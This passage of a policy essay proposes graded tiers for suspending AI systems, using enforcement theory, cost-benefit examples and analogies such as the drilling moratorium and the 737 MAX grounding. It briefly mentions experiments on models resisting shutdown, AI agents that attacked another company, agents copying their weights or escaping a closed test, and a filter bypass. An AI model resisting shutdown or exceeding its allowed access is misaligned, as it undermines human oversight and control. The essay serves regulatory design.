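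Practical reasons also favour preserving the model. Investigators need it and its records, officials may have been wrong about the danger, and customers may need the service back. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its model's weights after an order, whether or not the model can suffer. Storage is cheap, so even a small chance that a model's interests matter may justify keeping it, though not running it if it is dangerous.

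Deletion is still appropriate in some cases. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete models it had built with users' photographs. A suspension would have let the company keep models it should never have made. A stored model can also be stolen or secretly restarted, and that risk may be too great if the model could help someone build a weapon. Officials could require deletion in such cases once investigators had finished and a court had approved.

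Critics reject moral status as a reason for any of this. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, and that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. The experiments on shutdown give some support to the worry about control, although they did not test whether such training causes the problem. Leibo and colleagues add that companies decide how human their products seem and have a commercial reason to make them seem more so. If apparent distress counted against a suspension, a provider could make its chatbot harder to suspend by training it to plead.

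These are good reasons to ignore a system's supposed feelings when deciding whether to stop it, but they are weaker reasons against keeping a copy, since officials can do that without telling the model anything or believing anything it says. A pause might also harm a sentient AI system less than detention harms a person, because a model presumably experiences nothing while it is not running.

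## How graded tiers would be designed

Once an authority knows whom to address, it has to decide how much of the system to stop. Graded tiers would settle part of that choice in advance, but no country has enacted them for AI, so a designer has to draw on theories of enforcement, other safety laws and the AI cases since 2023.

### Why not use the strongest measure every time

The best-known argument for grading comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They described an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at its base and rarely used measures such as prosecution or closure at its top. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a review of how regulators have used the idea, summarises the main instruction as seeking compliance through the least intrusive response that is possible and acceptable, and escalating if it fails. Gunningham (2023) adds that a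 regulator escalates only when dialogue fails, and de-escalates when the firm responds well.

The lower steps help make the threat of the top one believable. A regulator that can only close a business will hesitate to do so over a small breach, and the business knows it. With several steps, the regulator can respond to a small breach with a mild measure, and the business can see that its next refusal will bring a harsher one.

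The economist George Stigler made a different argument, based on marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement that a heavier penalty adds. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, someone who has already committed an assault has no further legal reason to stop short of murder. Similarly, if any reportable fault in an AI system led to a total shutdown, a company with a small fault would face no extra penalty for leaving a large one unrepaired.

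Mookherjee and Png (1994) worked this out mathematically in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*. In their model, people choose how harmful an act to commit, and the authority monitors every act at the same rate but can vary the punishment. For the less harmful acts, each extra unit of harm should add less than one unit to the expected penalty, and the law should permit some very minor acts. An AI scheme likewise needs a minimum threshold of harm, so that it never covers a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. A suspension costs a company money, as a fine does, so it affects the company's incentives in much the same way even though it is not a punishment.

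The pyramid bases sanctions mainly on how a firm behaves, and marginal deterrence bases them on how much harm an act does. An emergency scheme needs to consider both, since a fully cooperative company can still be running a very dangerous system. The authority could choose the starting tier according to the danger, then tighten or relax the measure depending on how the company responds.

### Whether graduated enforcement works

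The evidence on responsive regulation is mixed. *Responsive regulation in practice* found 30 articles that directly measured the approach, covering 24 separate examples, 19 of which involved some form of escalation. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight examples and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no clear difference or the result depended on how individual officials applied it. Half of the favourable findings included no figures, and many of the studies examined a policy within five years of its start.

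In one of the successful cases, officials in China's Jiangsu province reversed the pyramid's usual order. They first enforced new energy rules formally and coercively, then became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Starting strictly may also suit AI, where an authority often knows least at the start.

A 2016 meta-analysis of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues also supports having several tools. Braithwaite, in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, quotes its conclusion that a mixture of agency interventions will probably have the biggest effect. That conclusion provides little evidence about the order in which to use the interventions.

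Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a summary by the same reviewer, describes several problems with escalation. Firms that do not know the rules well may experience it as bullying. Where the rule of law is weak, firms may take a gentle start as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator, which may then need to "go hard, go early". Officials may also pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones. The summary recommends training staff and explaining the escalation steps to firms in advance, so an AI authority should publish its tiers before it uses them. One agency should also control all the tiers where possible, because the review found responsive enforcement much harder to sustain across several bodies.

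These studies mostly concern tax offices and inspectorates that deal with the same firms for years. They measure whether firms comply rather than whether a partial restriction contains a danger, which nobody has yet tested for AI.

### A rule for choosing the measure

Under cost-benefit reasoning, the authority should choose the measure with the largest value of r × E − C, where E is the expected harm per day if nobody intervenes, r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and C is the measure's daily burden on others, such as users who lose a service. If every value is negative, the authority should do nothing.

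The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Measure | r | C | Best when E is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account limits | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 3 |
| Feature limits | 0.8 | 1 | 3 to about 106 |
| Full suspension | 0.98 | 20 | Above about 106 |

Account limits prevent half the harm at a cost of 0.1, so they are worthwhile once E exceeds 0.2. Feature limits prevent a further 30% of the harm at an extra cost of 0.9, which is worthwhile once E exceeds 3. Suspension prevents another 18% at an extra cost of 19, which is worthwhile only once E exceeds about 106.

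Officials need to compare suspending a system with the next mildest measure. If they compare it only with doing nothing, they will order too many suspensions. Suppose suspension would prevent harm worth 49 at a cost of 20, a net gain of 29 over doing nothing. If limiting the system's features would prevent harm worth 40 at a cost of 1, the net gain is 39, so feature limits are the better choice.

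The example also shows how a middle step, such as switching off one feature, protects users from needless shutdowns and victims from inaction. If the provider had never built a feature switch, suspension would become the best choice once E reached about 41 instead of 106. If the law allowed only suspension, the authority should not act until E reached about 20, and people would keep suffering up to $20 million of harm a day.

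Money is a crude measure of these harms, which often fall on people other than the users who would lose the service, as with Grok's fake images. Lawmakers might reasonably give the victims' losses more weight. If they counted harm to victims three times as heavily as inconvenience to users, the threshold for suspension would fall from about 106 to about 35.

### Irreversible harm and unknown danger

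The rule treats each day separately, which suits harm that builds up steadily, such as the harm from a biased hiring tool. It works much less well for a model that might escape its developer's control, because one more day's delay could remove any chance of stopping it.

Suppose officials see a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a disaster costing $500 billion. E is $500 million, and the rule favours suspension. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, E is $50 million and the rule favours feature limits. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart in an afternoon. In such cases officials should lean towards a short suspension, because they can lift it if it was a mistake but cannot undo the disaster.

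Officials may also not know E. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5 or 300. Suspension then has an average net gain of about $129 million a day, compared with $121 million for feature limits, so officials should suspend. If they knew E, they would use feature limits when it is 5 and suspension when it is 300, for an average gain of about $139 million a day. Finding out E is therefore worth roughly $9 million a day. If E turns out to be 5, every extra day of suspension wastes about $18 million compared with feature limits.

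Officials facing an unknown danger may be right to stop a system at once, but they should test it quickly. The law should make the order expire soon afterwards, so that they have to decide again.

Officials will rarely have figures like these, but they can estimate roughly how much harm each measure would prevent, how much it would burden other people, and how much more the next measure up would achieve. They should be especially sceptical about r, since a block prevents less harm than it appears to if users can evade it with a VPN.

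### A sample scheme

The five tiers below are an illustrative synthesis, and no legislature has proposed them as a set. Each tier's trigger sets the strongest measure an official may use, and the decision rule helps the official choose among measures up to that limit. An official may start at any tier whose trigger the facts meet.

| Tier | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Time limit | Review | Resumption conditions |
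|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve records | Signs of a serious fault or of concealment | One credible report | Duty inspector | 30 days | Senior official, on request | None, because the service keeps running |
| 2. Limit accounts | Particular accounts or agents are causing harm or trying to | Logs or victims' records that identify them | Duty inspector | 7 days; a senior official may renew | Independent reviewer, within 2 days of an objection | Automatic at expiry, or earlier once the holder has fixed the problem |
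| 3. Limit functions or places | Serious harm is likely and comes from one feature, place or type of use | A fault that testers can reproduce, or a pattern of incidents | Head of enforcement | 30 days, renewable on fresh evidence | Independent panel, within 7 days | The provider passes a test for that fault |
| 4. Suspend | Grave harm is imminent and tier 3 would not prevent it, or concealment leaves the authority unable to judge the danger | Written finding that explains why tier 3 would fail | Head of the authority | 7 days; only a judge may extend it, by up to 30 days at a time | Judge, by day 7 or sooner on request | Staged return through the lower tiers |
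| 5. Withdraw or recall | The provider cannot or will not remove a grave danger | Full evidence, tested at a hearing | Court, on the authority's application | No end date; the provider may reapply after 6 months | Appeal | The same checks as for a new system |

Most of the elements come from the cases and proposals already described.

| Element | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Preserving records | The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to keep a model's weights and operating records |
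| Acting on a credible report | The California DMV's power to demand information |
| Account limits | The Kill Switch Act's power to suspend an account; the credentials OpenAI revoked in July 2026 |
| Function and place limits | The freeway ban on Waymo; the image tools that xAI restricted in Grok |
| Imminent harm as a trigger | The Clean Air Act and South Korea's emergency shutdown |
| Concealment as a trigger | The 2023 suspension of Cruise |
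| Explaining why a milder measure would fail | California's "least restrictive" proposal |
| Senior decision-makers, then a judge, as time passes | English detention law |
| Renewal after 30 days | The Atlantic Council's proposed limit on emergency orders |
| Court decision before a permanent measure | Anthropic's draft bill, which would require a judge before any halt |
| Resumption tied to the fault | The Garante's conditions for ChatGPT |

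The seven-day periods are guesses. They are longer than the 96 hours English police may hold a suspect and far shorter than the 60 days in the Clean Air Act. They limit how long a restriction can rest on one official's judgement alone and do not set a deadline for repairs.

Under this scheme, the reproducible bypass of Fable's filters that officials had on 12 June 2026 would have justified tier 3 at most, probably a stricter filter on code-security requests. A suspension would have needed a written finding that filtering would fail, and a judge would have examined it within a week. Cruise would still have lost its permits in October 2023 because it withheld the video, but it would have had a court hearing within days. OpenAI's agents would have qualified for tier 1 in late May, when staff noticed the message board, but only if somebody had told the authority.

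### Blanket orders and the drilling moratorium

After a disaster, officials will want to stop everything that resembles its cause. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven crew members. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order halted work on 33 permitted wells, and companies that supplied the rigs sued.

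On 22 June 2010, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. Judge Martin Feldman found that the government had examined one rig's failure but had not analysed the danger from the 33 others, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. The department's report discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, yet the order applied from 500 feet. The report also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but eight of them publicly said they had not.

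The judge called the measure a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". He saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules, although the regulations allowed that. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, disagreed in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, saying that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause.

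Both comparisons can be right, depending on what the machines have in common. Aircraft of one type share a design, whereas at least nineteen companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs, so a fault on one rig was weaker evidence about the rest. Copies of one AI model are even more alike than aircraft of one type, so an order should normally cover them all. An order against every company's models of similar ability is closer to the drilling moratorium. The authority would need to show that the models shared the weakness, for example by demonstrating the same jailbreak on each.

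After the ruling, the department withdrew its order and issued another to the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed that finding. According to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012), the appeals court held that the second ban had not violated the injunction. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf, deepwater permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

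An AI authority could avoid review by reissuing a suspension whenever a judge struck one down. In detention cases, English law requires new evidence to detain someone again after a court refuses an extension. Once a judge strikes down a suspension, the sample scheme should likewise require new evidence for another order against the same system for the same fault, whatever legal power the authority cites.

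### Staged return and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers the best-developed example of lifting a full stop. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people (FlightGlobal, 2020). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, within days of the second crash and two days after China did. The FAA had little evidence at that point. It told other countries' regulators that investigators had found "some similarities between the two accidents" (FAA, 2019). It did not know the cause, but the scale of the possible harm justified starting with a full stop.

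Even near-total flight bans have allowed operations that could safely continue. The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their flights. EASA (2019) banned only commercial flights and noted that its directive did not cover ferry flights, which move an empty aircraft.

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the ban but did not return the whole fleet to service at once. Operators of aircraft already on the US register had to make the required corrections before each plane's next flight, train pilots and carry out maintenance. The FAA wanted proof that operators had removed the danger, but Perez points out that the return did not depend on the accident investigations being complete.

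An AI provider could return to service in finer stages than an airline. It could restore a system to testers, then to organisations whose identity it has checked, then to the public with risky features off, and finally in full. If a fault reappeared, it could go back to the previous stage within minutes. The authority should state in advance what each stage requires, such as the share of known attacks that a new filter must block and the share of harmless requests it may wrongly refuse.

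Aviation is an imperfect guide to lifting suspensions because engineers can certify a repaired flight-control system against established standards, while a filter that blocks one jailbreak is little evidence that the next will fail. To have a tier 4 suspension lifted, a provider should have to show only that it has fixed the known fault and close variants of it. Nobody could prove that a general-purpose model is safe against everything, so requiring that proof could make the suspension permanent without the hearing that tier 5 requires.

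The FAA's order set no end date. Under the sample scheme, a judge would have had to renew it about 20 times, mostly as a formality. The law could allow 90-day extensions once the provider acknowledges the fault and needs time to repair it.

### Hospitals and other dependent users

A suspension does most damage where people cannot wait for the service to return. The simplest answer is to exempt organisations that the provider has already vetted. Suppose, in the invented example, that exempting hospitals and utilities cuts the daily damage a suspension does from 20 to 8 but also lowers r from 0.98 to 0.95. Suspension with exemptions then becomes the best choice from about 47, instead of 106 without them, and complete suspension becomes the best choice only from about 400. Exemptions would let an authority protect the public sooner. But they leave a working system that attackers could reach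 by stealing a hospital's passwords, so exempt users should accept closer monitoring.

Exempting a hospital from a suspension does not help if the fault endangers its own patients. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service when AI is interrupted, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Perez finds no such duty in existing law. Rules for each sector would set the minimum. The supervising authority would also need a plan for working without a system it had ordered stopped. The duty would cost money every year, even in years without a suspension, so lawmakers should probably limit it to services whose failure could kill people or cut off essentials.

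Stopping a system safely can also take several steps. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and left it held by hand brakes and air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Ordering an AI agent to stop while it is paying wages or adjusting a water pump could do harm in a similar way. A tier 4 order should therefore state which tasks the provider must finish, which it must hand to a person, and which it must abandon.

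### Companies that hide incidents

Every tier depends on information, much of which only the company has. If reporting a fault leads directly to a shutdown, the company has a reason not to report it. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing findings with the government's AI testing centre if disclosures can trigger enforcement. It recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

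A scheme is much more likely to receive fault reports if it responds to most of them with a narrow measure. Suppose that reporting a fault leads to a feature limit that costs the company $5 million, and that a company that hides the fault has a 10% chance of being caught. The penalty for hiding must then exceed $50 million for reporting to be the less expensive choice. If reporting would instead lead to a suspension that costs $100 million, the penalty must exceed $1 billion. Few legislatures would set a fine that high.

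The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted its Audit Policy in 1995, after regulators had severely penalised companies that found their own violations. The policy offers lower civil penalties, and may spare a firm criminal prosecution, if the firm discovers a violation, discloses it, corrects it and prevents a repeat. An AI law could offer lower fines on the same conditions. It should not promise to leave a dangerous system running in return for a report, because the public would bear the risk.

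An authority also needs sources that the company does not control. Perez notes that California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Perez wants deployers to report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the EU AI Act has them tell the provider first. If a deployer gave credible evidence, Perez's proposal would require the authority to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. In the sample scheme, such a report would be enough for tier 1, which does the company little harm if the deployer is wrong.

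Concealment should raise the tier when it prevents the authority from judging the danger. The authority should not treat every late or incomplete report as concealment, because engineers often don't understand an incident in its first days. OpenAI, for example, took four days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Harm too fast for any ladder

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the classic enforcement pyramid, in which regulators always begin with the mildest measures and use coercion only as a last resort. Starting with the mildest measures would be reckless against an agent that is copying itself to new servers or placing thousands of trades a minute, so the scheme must let regulators go straight to the strongest powers in an emergency.

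A duty official could order an immediate full stop and could also order customers to disable copies on their own machines, a power that normally belongs to tier 5. The order would lapse after 24 hours unless the head of the authority confirmed it, and the seven-day limit would run from the first order. Because the stop would be short, the official could act on weaker evidence than a longer suspension would need. At the invented cost of $20 million a day, a mistaken three-hour stop would cost $2.5 million, which is modest if the alternative might be a disaster.

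Some AI systems may not cooperate with being stopped, so the controls behind every tier should work without the system's help.

Even a duty official needs minutes to understand an alert, and some harm will already be done by then. Perez considers courts and agencies least equipped against a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. Somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger a stop in those cases. Railways solved a version of this problem. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the track. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Later, crews clipped a wire across the rails, which turned the signals behind them to danger without anyone having to make a decision.

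An AI provider could build similar automatic stops for a short list of events, such as an agent copying its model's weights or reaching the internet from a closed test. Each stop would last until a person had checked the cause. On 27 June, an automatic stop would have made OpenAI's staff justify restarting the run, which they instead let continue. The triggers will sometimes fire for harmless reasons, and frequent false alarms would tempt engineers to switch them off, so the list should stay short and the authority should test the triggers regularly.

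Perez also proposes delaying when certain actions become final. A bank could hold an agent's transfer before settlement, or a cloud service could keep deleted files recoverable for a set period. Stopping the agent or service late would then still prevent much of the harm. The delay would inconvenience ordinary customers and be dangerous in some settings, such as when a patient urgently needs a change in treatment, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.
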